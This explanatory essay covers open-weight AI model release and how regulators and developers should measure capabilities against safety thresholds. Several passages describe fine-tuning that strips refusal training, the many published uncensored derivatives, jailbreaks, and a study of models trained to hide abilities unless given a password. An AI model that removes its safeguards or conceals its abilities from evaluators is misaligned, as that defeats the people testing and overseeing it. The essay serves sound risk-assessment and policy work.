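# Open-weight release and the standard for judging what an AI model can do

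## Open weights and three ways to define what a model can do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Someone with a copy of the weights can use the model without repeating that training.

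Many people call these models "open source", but the term usually overstates what the developer has shared. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The missing parts matter less for questions of danger than one might expect. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model.

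### What a downloader can do

A user of a hosted service sends requests to the developer's computers and receives answers, while the weights stay on those computers. Someone who downloads the model has a copy of the weights. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described the consequences in 2024. Downloaders can customise the model in ways its developer never planned. They can run it on their own machines or rented ones, which suits a hospital that wants to keep its patient records in-house, and also someone who wants to hide what they are doing. The developer can no longer control or see what downloaders do with the model.

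The most important kind of customising is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data or tasks. A downloader can also store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, delete some of the weights, or merge the model with another. A downloader can also leave the weights unchanged and build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or a way to divide up work. Customising generally takes far less computing power and expertise than training a new model.

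Anyone who modifies a model can publish the modified copy, called a derivative. This matters most for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and skill. But a single well-equipped team can remove the safeguards and post the result for download by people who could not have done the work themselves.

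### Which controls the developer loses

On a hosted service, every request passes through the developer's machines. This lets the developer filter out dangerous requests and answers, monitor use for signs of abuse, check who its customers are, and ban the accounts of those who break the rules. The developer loses all of these controls when it publishes the weights. It may ship a filter with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a downloader can trivially switch it off.

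Updates and recall depend instead on the developer holding the only copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of that model a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

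Hosting sites can still remove a model, which will stop many casual users but won't affect copies people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could take it down. Licence terms still apply formally after release, but they don't prevent misuse in practice. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence forbade.

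Safeguards built in through training remain in the weights after release. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and can keep hazardous material out of the training data. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to undo either measure.

Users also get around the safeguards on hosted models. They do this with prompts called jailbreaks, and some have used developers' own fine-tuning services to remove safety training. But the developer of a hosted model can respond by blocking the prompt or closing the account.

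### Access comes in degrees

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a scale of access to AI models, with several steps between keeping a model inside the laboratory and letting anyone download it. A company may offer a model only through its own application, as Midjourney does with its image generator. It may let other people's software send requests to the model through a programming interface (an API). A further step is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers supply training data and the company adjusts the model on its own machines. The next step is to publish the weights, and the last is to publish the data and code as well.

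A developer can also give the weights only to approved people. Özcan and colleagues suggest verified-access programmes modelled on UK Biobank, a medical database open only to vetted researchers. Another option is to widen access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened broader access through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

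*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because every control on the closed side ends there. That seems right for control, but customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can change a model's behaviour before that point, while the developer sees the training data and can end the arrangement. Vetted download falls between hosted fine-tuning and public release. The developer knows who has the weights and can hold them to a contract, but if one recipient leaks a copy, the weights are effectively public.

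### Thresholds and elicitation

Several AI companies, and some governments, tie their precautions to what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a rule or policy requires action. Anthropic defines it, in a (2025) passage quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, as a level set in advance that signals a need for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The required action varies. Zhang describes policies under which crossing a lower threshold might restrict a model to verified users, and crossing a higher one might keep it from public release.

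The result of testing whether a model has reached a threshold depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, testers who do this badly will underestimate the model. Because a test score depends on both the model and the testers' effort, a rule that sets a threshold has to specify whose effort counts.

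### Three standards, one model

In a hypothetical case, a rule requires strict safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more out of 100 on a test of some dangerous skill. A developer tests its new model as it intends to publish it, with the refusal training intact, and this as-released version scores 48. A competent outside team fine-tunes a copy that scores 57, and nobody knows how high a score a better team could reach.

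*Demonstrated capability* is what a model has actually done in a test. If the rule covers only the model as released, the score is 48, well below the threshold. Anyone can check the result, but a developer who wants a low score has little reason to try for a high one. The outside team's 57 is also a demonstrated score, but it belongs to the derivative the team made, so a rule that covers only the released model would not count it.

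*Reasonably elicitable capability* is what an assumed downloader, an actor with a stated amount of skill, money and time, could get from a model. If that actor resembles the outside team, the best estimate is 57. The model still passes, but a richer team or a few more months might erase the margin. The result under this standard therefore depends almost entirely on the resources the assumed downloader is given.

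*Merely possible capability* is what someone might get from the model with no limit on effort. Here the 57 shows only that the ceiling is at least 57. No further test can show that it is below 60, since the next attempt may always do better. In a February 2026 address to Canada's House of Commons, which Zhang quotes, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger made the general point that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Also, if the standard is taken literally, someone with unlimited resources could keep training until the original weights hardly mattered, and the standard would no longer be measuring the model.

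| Standard | Whose effort counts | Figure for the invented model | Result against a threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The evaluator's, on the model as released | 48 | Below, by 12 points |
| Reasonably elicitable | A stated actor's, within stated limits | About 57 | Below, by about 3 points |
| Merely possible | Anyone's, without limit | Unknown, at least 57 | No test can settle it |

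Real rules rarely fit these definitions exactly, but several use wording that belongs to the middle row. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" seriously dangerous performance. The software trade association SIIA (2024) stressed this phrase in its comments to the government. The word "easily" limits the effort but doesn't specify whose effort it is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), calls for elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing a reasonable range of the changes that a malicious party could feasibly make.

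Tse and colleagues would judge open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, which they describe as the worst case. Even a well-resourced actor has a limited budget, though, so this is the reasonably elicitable standard applied to a downloader with ample resources.

### Removing refusals and adding ability

The outside team's nine extra points could have come from two sources. Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing, which exposes ability it already had, and it can also teach the model something new. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. In these terms, removing refusals changes only performance.

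The clearest illustration is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers describe worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss before its release. In this kind of fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, a developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible to see how far a misuser could get. On one set of long-form biology questions, the version intended for release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so the score is no evidence about the model's knowledge of biology. The researchers then trained a copy further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its ability on general benchmarks. The researchers also trained for biological skill directly, using specialist data and a web browser, and they attribute the improvement in biology scores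 partly to the end of refusals and partly to added ability.

The split matters because the two changes are not equally hard to make. Suppose refusals accounted for six of the invented model's nine missing points. Then the published file already contained the ability to score 54, and anyone who found a derivative with the refusals removed could use it. Casper and colleagues put the number of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. Only someone with suitable data and skill, or with access to that person's work, would get the last three points. If refusals accounted for just one point, an ordinary user with a refusal-free copy would have a model that scores 49, and far fewer people would have one that scores 57.

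A model can also gain new abilities without further training. Casper and colleagues report an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A scaffold that searches the web might have a similar effect, although they know of no test that directly compares a large model using such a scaffold to look up an unfamiliar subject with one that already knows the subject.

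### The question

A capability score alone does not measure risk, however it was obtained. People measure risk in two ways. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already create. Absolute risk is the total risk once a model is available, regardless of what else exists.

While the invented model stays on its developer's servers, there is a case for judging it by the 48. If that figure turns out to be too low, the developer can add a filter, ban the people who found the weakness, or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of these things, and any comparable team could reach the outside team's 57. This is the basic argument for moving a model to a stricter standard when its weights are published, though the argument changes if an equally capable model is already free to download.

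## Why test scores may understate what a released model can do

The argument for judging a released model more strictly rests on five claims. A low score may show only that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. Downloaders can use methods the testers did not try. There are many downloaders, and their tools will go on improving for years. Any downloader who finds a method that works can publish it for the rest to use. The developer cannot take the model back. These claims do not prove that a particular model is dangerous, but if all five hold, a low score on release day is weak evidence about what people will eventually get the model to do.

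### The steps of the argument

A model may fail a test because the testers wrote a poor prompt, gave it the wrong tools or trained it too little. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, therefore treats any one-time elicitation effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such testing is to find an upper bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that precautions have to cover more than the demonstrated capability, and that nobody can be certain how much more.

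The methods used to elicit a model's abilities greatly affect its test results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites tests by the evaluation group METR on certain tasks that models carry out as agents. There, changing the elicitation methods affected the results much more than changing the model version did.

Testers have deadlines and try only a few methods, while people who download a model can try any method, including those that require the weights. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few worked examples, or writing the opening of its answer, worked fairly well. Steering the model's internal activations did not work, so a tester who tried only that would have wrongly reported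 that the ability was missing. Because the researchers hid the ability themselves, the experiment provides evidence that methods differ, but little evidence of how much hidden ability ordinary models have.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* doubts that any team of testers a developer hires, however good, could stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Researchers also keep working after the test ends, and they may develop better fine-tuning methods and scaffolds. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds that a model might later use other, newer models as tools. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

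Because anyone can publish a modified version of an open-weight model, the best result matters more than the typical one. Release is also irreversible. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that developers should do elicitation testing before release whenever they will have no control afterwards.

### Writing it as a formula

Let C(b,t) be the best score anyone could get from a model with budget b at time t. The budget includes labour and computing power as well as money. Suppose a developer spends b₀ on testing at the time of release, t = 0, and records a score of s. Then, for any larger budget B and later time T:

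s ≤ C(b₀, 0) ≤ C(B, T)

The first inequality reflects that the testers may have missed the best method they could afford. The second reflects that people who download the model may have more money and newer methods. The danger depends on the number on the right, so a rule that compares s, the number on the left, with the threshold can understate it.

More effort can also make a model worse, for example when careless fine-tuning damages skills it already had. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, has to assume that a larger elicitation budget only adds to what a system can distinguish, though it notes that a different prompt can suppress a distinction as well as introduce one. C(b,t) avoids this problem because it is the *best* score within a budget, and a team with more money can always use the cheaper method. C also should not fall over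 time for a released model, since the file stays the same and old methods still work on it.

For the invented model with a threshold of 60, s is 48, and C is at least 57 at the outside team's budget.

A hosted provider can restrict the options behind C. Suppose that two years after launch someone publishes a scaffold that raises the invented model's score to 63. A provider that repeats its tests will notice, and it can block the scaffold or filter the dangerous requests. If that works, the best score its users can reach drops back below 60. A developer that has released the weights can run the same test and get 63, but it cannot bring the score down.

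Redwood Research recommends repeated testing because developers can notice a dangerous improvement and respond, as long as the model stays secure on their servers. OpenAI also plans to reassess its evaluations as elicitation improves. Reassessing an open-weight model can inform the next release and warn defenders, but it cannot change the release already made.

### The 2023 argument about cheaper fine-tuning

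*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this argument, which concerned the falling price of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning became cheaper. A method called LoRA trains a small set of added numbers instead of the full weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of trained parameters about 10,000-fold with little apparent loss of performance. Combining LoRA with lower numerical precision cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold.

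The other trend was cost sharing. Researchers had found ways to train a model across scattered computers with slow connections. In one case the network was 100 times slower than a data centre's, yet training took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Two groups could also divide the work by fine-tuning copies of the same model, one for a language and the other for a task, and merging them into a model that did the task in that language. In the notation above, lower costs raise C for a given b, and cost sharing raises the b that a group of small actors can put together.

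Chan and colleagues also argued that even a well-funded laboratory could pursue only a few projects at once, while the open-source community could pursue many. OpenAI then had 375 employees and Anthropic reportedly 160. Those figures are long out of date, but the argument still has some force because only part of a developer's staff tests for dangerous capabilities.

They anticipated the objection that better algorithms would soon let anyone train a dangerous model from scratch. They calculated that if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost halved every nine months, it would still take about 12 years to reach $1,000. Society could use that time to prepare, for instance by developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. The calculation doesn't account for another developer publishing an equally capable model for free, which would be quicker. That possibility is now the more serious challenge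 to the argument, and its strength depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is already available.

According to the paper, the models of 2023 were probably not much help with chemical weapons. It predicted that downloaders would remove safeguards cheaply, but left open whether malicious groups could find the data to add new dangerous skills.

Models have also grown. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, about 41 billion of them active for an average prompt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). At the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up almost two terabytes. Fine-tuning a model of a given size has become cheaper, but this growth makes published derivatives more important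 to the argument than the 2023 paper suggested.

### Many attempts with a small chance each

Suppose each team that tries to push a model past a threshold has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and the teams' results are independent. The chance that at least one of n teams succeeds is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 5% for 10 teams, 39% for 100, and 99% for 1,000. A developer that made ten attempts of this quality would probably fail every time, and could then release a model that at least one of 1,000 outside teams would almost certainly push past the threshold.

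This example shows the argument at its strongest, but it assumes that the attempts are independent. Real teams read the same papers, copy each other's code and train on the same public datasets. If 1,000 teams use only 20 different recipes, and success depends entirely on the recipe, there are only 20 independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%.

A second problem is that the ability may be out of reach for every team. The 0.5% might reflect each team's luck, or mostly our uncertainty about whether any team can succeed. The table compares three cases in which each team, taken alone, has the same 0.5% chance.

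| Assumption | 10 teams | 100 teams | 1,000 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success is possible, and each team has a 0.5% chance | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| There is a 50% chance that success is possible; if it is, each team has a 1% chance | 4.8% | 32% | 50% |
| There is a 5% chance that success is possible; if it is, each team has a 10% chance | 3.3% | 5% | 5% |

The chance of a success among 1,000 teams ranges from 5% to 99% across these cases, yet ten failed attempts would hardly help a developer tell them apart. The number of downloaders therefore matters a lot if success is possible but hard to achieve, and not at all if it is impossible.

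The number of serious attempts is also unknown. Download counts are a poor guide because most people who download a model aren't trying to make it dangerous. But a team that improves a model's programming skills for ordinary reasons may also make it better at hacking, without thinking of that as an attempt.

### Hidden abilities and missing ones

Whether the chance is close to zero depends partly on whether the model already has the ability in some hidden form. An actor with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability with very little data and computing power, according to Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Teaching the model a new ability requires more information, and the amount is easier to predict. But before fine-tuning, a model with a hidden ability and one without it can get identical scores.

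Their proposed measure, excess description length, estimates how much useful information the training adds to the model. Before each training example, they record how poorly the model predicts the correct answer, measured in bits. They subtract the average number of bits by which the finished model still misses on new examples, then add up the differences:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final average loss on new examples)

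If the losses on three successive examples are 4, 2 and 1 bits, and the finished model's average loss is 1 bit, the total excess loss is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 bits. The paper develops the idea with proofs and toy models, so it doesn't yet give regulators a test for large models. But it suggests that if a model gains a broad skill from only a few examples, it probably already had that skill, and many people who download the model could find it.

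Some evidence suggests that tests now miss fairly little of what a model can do. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, on the page for *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, guesses that the gap between what models can do and what people get from them has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. The contributor reasons that developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and so already draws out much of its ability. The contributor allows that messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check, may be an exception.

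Thinking Machines trained copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and reported in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that this did not reveal substantially greater capability. That is reassuring about removing refusals, the easiest modification, but it is weaker evidence about what a team could achieve with specialist data and a good scaffold.

### Objection: closed models leak too

Supporters of open weights argue that the comparison makes closed models look safer than they are. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, warns that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft coordinated the letter and 235 companies signed it. Theft is a real possibility. The speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published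 by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions debate about whether developers can keep a determined state from stealing their models, and for how long.

Customers can also change closed models without stealing them. Chan and colleagues noted that in 2023 OpenAI charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of training data to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's service supplied the code and the computers, so fine-tuning was easier for a beginner than it would have been with downloaded weights.

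These points weaken any rule that judges a hosted model only by its normal behaviour, with refusals intact. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer should test it with fine-tuning. If its weights are likely to be stolen, the developer should know what a thief could do with them. These are reasons to test closed models harder, but they don't justify testing open models less.

Releasing a model's weights also creates more exposure than hosted fine-tuning or the risk of theft. Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning is riskier than ordinary access but less risky than releasing the weights, because the provider can monitor customers and cut them off. The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning is sound. A theft may never happen, and a state that steals a model may prefer to keep it to itself, whereas publishing the weights is certain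 to make them available to everyone. The letter accepts that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

### Objection: with unlimited effort, every model fails

If b has no limit, C(b,t) exceeds any threshold for any model, since a team with enough money could retrain the model completely. Every release would then fail the standard, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide which ones to worry about.

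This is a good objection to judging a model by what is merely possible. The standard should therefore limit the budget and consider how much the released weights contribute. Suppose a team with $10 million could reach 61 starting from the invented model but only 40 starting from scratch. Most of the danger then comes from the release. If a team with $1 billion could reach 90 either way, the release makes no difference to that team.

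European Commission guidance sets a similar threshold for a different purpose. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a "provider" with their own duties only if the modification uses more than roughly a third of the original model's training compute. That is far too high a budget to assume for a downloader, because a third of a leading model's training compute could cost tens of millions of dollars, while removing refusals can cost very little. Riegler and colleagues also point out that building a scaffold uses no training compute, so the rule would not cover it however much the scaffold improved the model.

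Even with a fixed budget, testers can only forecast whether a model will stay below a threshold. A reply in the forum thread *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* proposes estimating a range of likely capabilities instead of seeking strict guarantees, and acting if the 95% upper bound crosses the threshold. For the invented model, a developer might forecast that its assumed downloader will most likely reach 57 within two years, with a 95% upper bound of 62. The developer would then apply the strict safeguards even though nobody had yet scored 60. The forecast would depend on evidence about how fast C rises after a release, and there is still little of it.

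Redwood Research is more hopeful about a limited set of opponents. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use a model, and is probably more skilled. As the open-source community publishes better methods, the testers can read the same papers as the terrorists. But this argument omits the modified versions that others may publish once a model is released. If someone more skilled than the testers has posted one, a lone attacker can use it without matching the testers' skill. The developer therefore has to decide whose work to assume a downloader can use, as well as what the downloader can do alone.

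### Objection: openness brings scrutiny and defence

Open weights let many outsiders look for faults. Tse and colleagues say that researchers can check a developer's claims, that red teams can attack a model with the same tools a criminal would use, and that some research on how models work internally requires the weights. They suggest that collective safety efforts might justify raising the capability thresholds for open models over time. Defenders can also adapt the models. For example, Thinking Machines says the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

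As more people test a model, the demonstrated score s rises towards C and becomes a better measure of what the model can do. But most of this testing happens after release. If outsiders then discover that the model was past the threshold all along, it is too late for the developer to keep the weights private. Giving vetted outsiders access before release would provide some of the benefit earlier, though with fewer testers.

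Defensive uses reduce the harm a capability does without changing the capability itself, so they belong in the decision about release but shouldn't lower the estimate of what the model can do. A regulator that scored the invented model at 63 could still reasonably allow its release if defenders would gain more than attackers. That might be plausible for software, where the same model can find a flaw and help repair it. It seems less likely for biological weapons, where a defence may require new drugs and years of work. Chan and colleagues doubted that cheaper fine-tuning would do much to help states catch attackers, because states usually lack sensors in the right places, and better analysis doesn't supply them. Both they and Thinking Machines regard the overall balance between attack and defence as uncertain.

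### Objection: release changes the safeguards and leaves the capability alone

On one view, a model is exactly as capable after release as before, because publishing its weights doesn't change them, and only the developer's control over the model changes. A regulator should therefore measure capability the same way for all models and require stronger safeguards for open ones.

This is partly right, because C(b,t) as a whole depends on the weights and the methods available in the world, and publication does not immediately change either. But a rule needs a single number, so whoever writes it has to choose a budget b and a date t. Riegler and colleagues argue that capability is "elicited, not intrinsic", meaning that a score always reflects somebody's prompts, scaffold and training as well as the model. Publication changes whose efforts are relevant and for how long, so it changes which value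 of C the regulator needs to estimate.

OpenAI's framework calls for separate Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, but the way testers measure capabilities still depends on how the model will be released. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they are supposed to match their methods to the access users are expected to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if the company will release the weights. The framework also lists releasing the weights among the changes that can make an earlier Capabilities Report out of date.

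A regulator could avoid adjusting the measurement by testing every model, open or closed, with refusals removed and with the fine-tuning and scaffolding that a capable downloader would use. It could then credit hosted models for their filters and monitoring when deciding what safeguards to require. The objection would hold under that system, because release would change only the safeguards. Testing would cost more, since even models that never leave their developers' servers would need to be tested this way. But the release decision for the invented model would use an estimate of at least 57, and its developer could not rely on the 48.

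## Which downloader a rule should assume, and where the threshold should sit

A usable rule has to name the actor it assumes, because estimating what people could get from a released model requires choosing a budget, which depends on who is using the model. A student with a laptop and a state weapons programme can download the same file. If the rule covers "any downloader", it in effect covers the state, and almost any capable model might fail. Under a rule written for the typical downloader, regulators would assess only what someone who wants help with homework could get from the model.

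Researchers agree more on what kind of test to run than on which downloader to assume. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of open weights requires malicious fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues still list the choice of modifications to include in such a test as an open question, and the answer depends largely on what the assumed downloader can do and afford.

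### Six attributes of a threat actor

Zhang proposes describing an adversary by six attributes. Technical sophistication is skill with AI models. Prior domain knowledge is expertise in the harmful field, such as microbiology or hacking, before any help from AI. Organisational capacity is the group's size and structure. Operational infrastructure is the equipment and access the actor already has, and financial capacity is what the actor could still buy. Time horizon is how long the actor will pursue the goal, including preparation. Each attribute has five tiers, except operational infrastructure, which has four.

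| Attribute | Lowest tier | Third tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Builds workflows and tools around a model | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Some specific expertise; can plan an approach | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of two to four | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
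| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Its own purpose-built facilities | Large facilities it can sustain |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | One week to one month | Over six months |

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of the forty terrorist plots in Oftedal's 2015 study of Western Europe cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. Zhang puts a dedicated computing cluster for fine-tuning open-weight models in the $50,000 to $1 million tier, and large-scale malicious fine-tuning, such as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, in the $1 million to $10 million tier. Few of the plotters in Oftedal's study could therefore have paid for a serious fine-tuning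 attempt of their own. Those plots date from 1994 to 2013 and had nothing to do with AI, but they suggest that attackers' own budgets are often small.

The evidence on time is rougher. Zhang cites data on 272 terrorist cases in the United States. About a quarter of the plans took 20 days or less, and another quarter took more than 285. For hacking, Zhang uses the time intruders spend inside a network before anyone detects them, a median of 14 days in 2025. This measure excludes preparation time, and Zhang treats both figures only as proxies.

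Two examples show why a single label such as "moderately capable" is not enough. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and has several months, less than $1,000 and the use of a shared university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five with good technical skills and up to $1 million, but limited knowledge of its targets and no more than a week. The researcher already knows the subject, so Zhang suggests recruiting participants with similar expertise and testing whether the model helps with planning. For the criminals, it is more useful to test whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge over several sessions.

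Developers rarely give this much detail. Zhang compared the safety policies that twelve of them had published by April 2026. The coding company Magic, whose policy mentions a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, came closest to a full description. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and some gave only a category, such as "terrorists". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for chemical and biological weapons or for hacking. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers state and non-state actors, which is a very wide range.

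The vagueness matters when someone has to design a test. Zhang asks whether five attempts at a task or a hundred better reflect an attacker's time and money, a choice that could determine whether a model passes. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no descriptions of adversaries, although they can do the least about misuse after release. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests, but its account of the test doesn't include the assumed misuser's budget or skill level.

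Zhang wants developers to fill in all six attributes before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know its results. That would stop a developer from choosing a weak adversary after seeing a worrying score. The developer would still need a way to choose the adversary, and Zhang leaves the acceptable level of risk to later work.

### What a novice can borrow

Tse and colleagues sort downloaders into four tiers by skill and resources. Ordinary users don't change the weights and use existing software and published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single computing node with public tools. Professional teams can fine-tune a model fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise and proprietary data, and their money and computing power are comparable to those of a developer's own team.

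Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between the tiers matters more than any single tier, because an ordinary user can download and run what a professional team has published. Zhang's graduate researcher, for instance, cannot fine-tune a model but can download a published derivative, since even an actor in the lowest infrastructure tier has access to publicly available resources. A test that gave this researcher only the original model would therefore underestimate the danger.

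People publish such derivatives in large numbers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face with their safety behaviour removed, and 8,164 compressed copies in formats that run on consumer hardware, between January 2024 and early March 2026. At least 1,055 producers made the originals, and 61% of them published only one. The copying was far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed models, so a model can spread without its producer running a distribution operation.

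These counts are good evidence that a novice can find a model that won't refuse, but much weaker evidence that a novice can find one with new dangerous skills. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading model, made up 41% of the entries. 10a Labs was also counting the removal of safeguards, which is easier than teaching a model advanced biology. The typical republisher in the data looks more like a skilled developer than a well-resourced actor.

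If a rule assumes the strongest plausible republisher, it has to consider motive as well as ability. A state that had turned a model into a good weapons adviser would probably keep it secret, and a criminal group might prefer to sell access. The strongest team likely to publish its work may be a well-meaning one, such as a university laboratory or security company that improves a model's skills and wants others to use the result. For large models, the rule would then assume a professional team with perhaps $1 million and exclude many actors who could do more but would not share their work.

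A published file also carries only part of the team's ability. Suppose the outside team that got 57 from the invented model publishes its derivative. A novice might get only 53 from it because they write worse prompts and don't notice the model's mistakes. If the team publishes its scaffold too, the novice may get closer to 57. The republisher's work therefore determines which file the novice starts from, but the novice's own skill still affects the result. A sensible rule would test what the actor of concern can do with their own resources, starting from the best version of the model that someone is likely to publish.

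That leaves the choice of actor, and the strongest one is not always the one a release helps most. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that a sophisticated adversary may steal, buy or build an adequate substitute even if the developer withholds the weights. In Commey's model, the expected capability that a release adds for an actor, t years later, is:

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the actor, and λ is the rate at which the actor would otherwise find a substitute. Commey's baseline for a sophisticated adversary is λ = 0.95 a year, an average wait of just over a year. At that rate, release adds 39% of q at one year and 15% at two. For an opportunist with no other route, λ is close to zero, and release adds nearly all of q at both dates. The rates are illustrative rather than measured, but they show why a threshold on help to novices making weapons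 should assume a different downloader from a threshold on help to state programmes.

Commey also assumes that refusals in released weights will deter some opportunists, even though experts can remove those refusals. That seems reasonable for people who act on impulse and use whatever model they already have. It is a poor assumption about anyone willing to search for a derivative, since thousands are available.

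### Higher scores and lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues recommend two changes for open-weight models. First, they would replace the as-released score with an estimate of what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. Second, they would lower the capability threshold, so that an open-weight model counts as dangerous at a level that would be acceptable in a hosted one. They argue for the lower threshold because people can use open weights in a wider range of settings, and a wider range of people can modify and misuse them.

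Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower the threshold should be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), which they cite for their safety margin, gives an example. It suggests that for a model intended for open release, the threshold should be about halfway to the level of a human expert, where a developer might otherwise draw its red line. The report presents this as a prudent margin and does not derive the halfway point from data.

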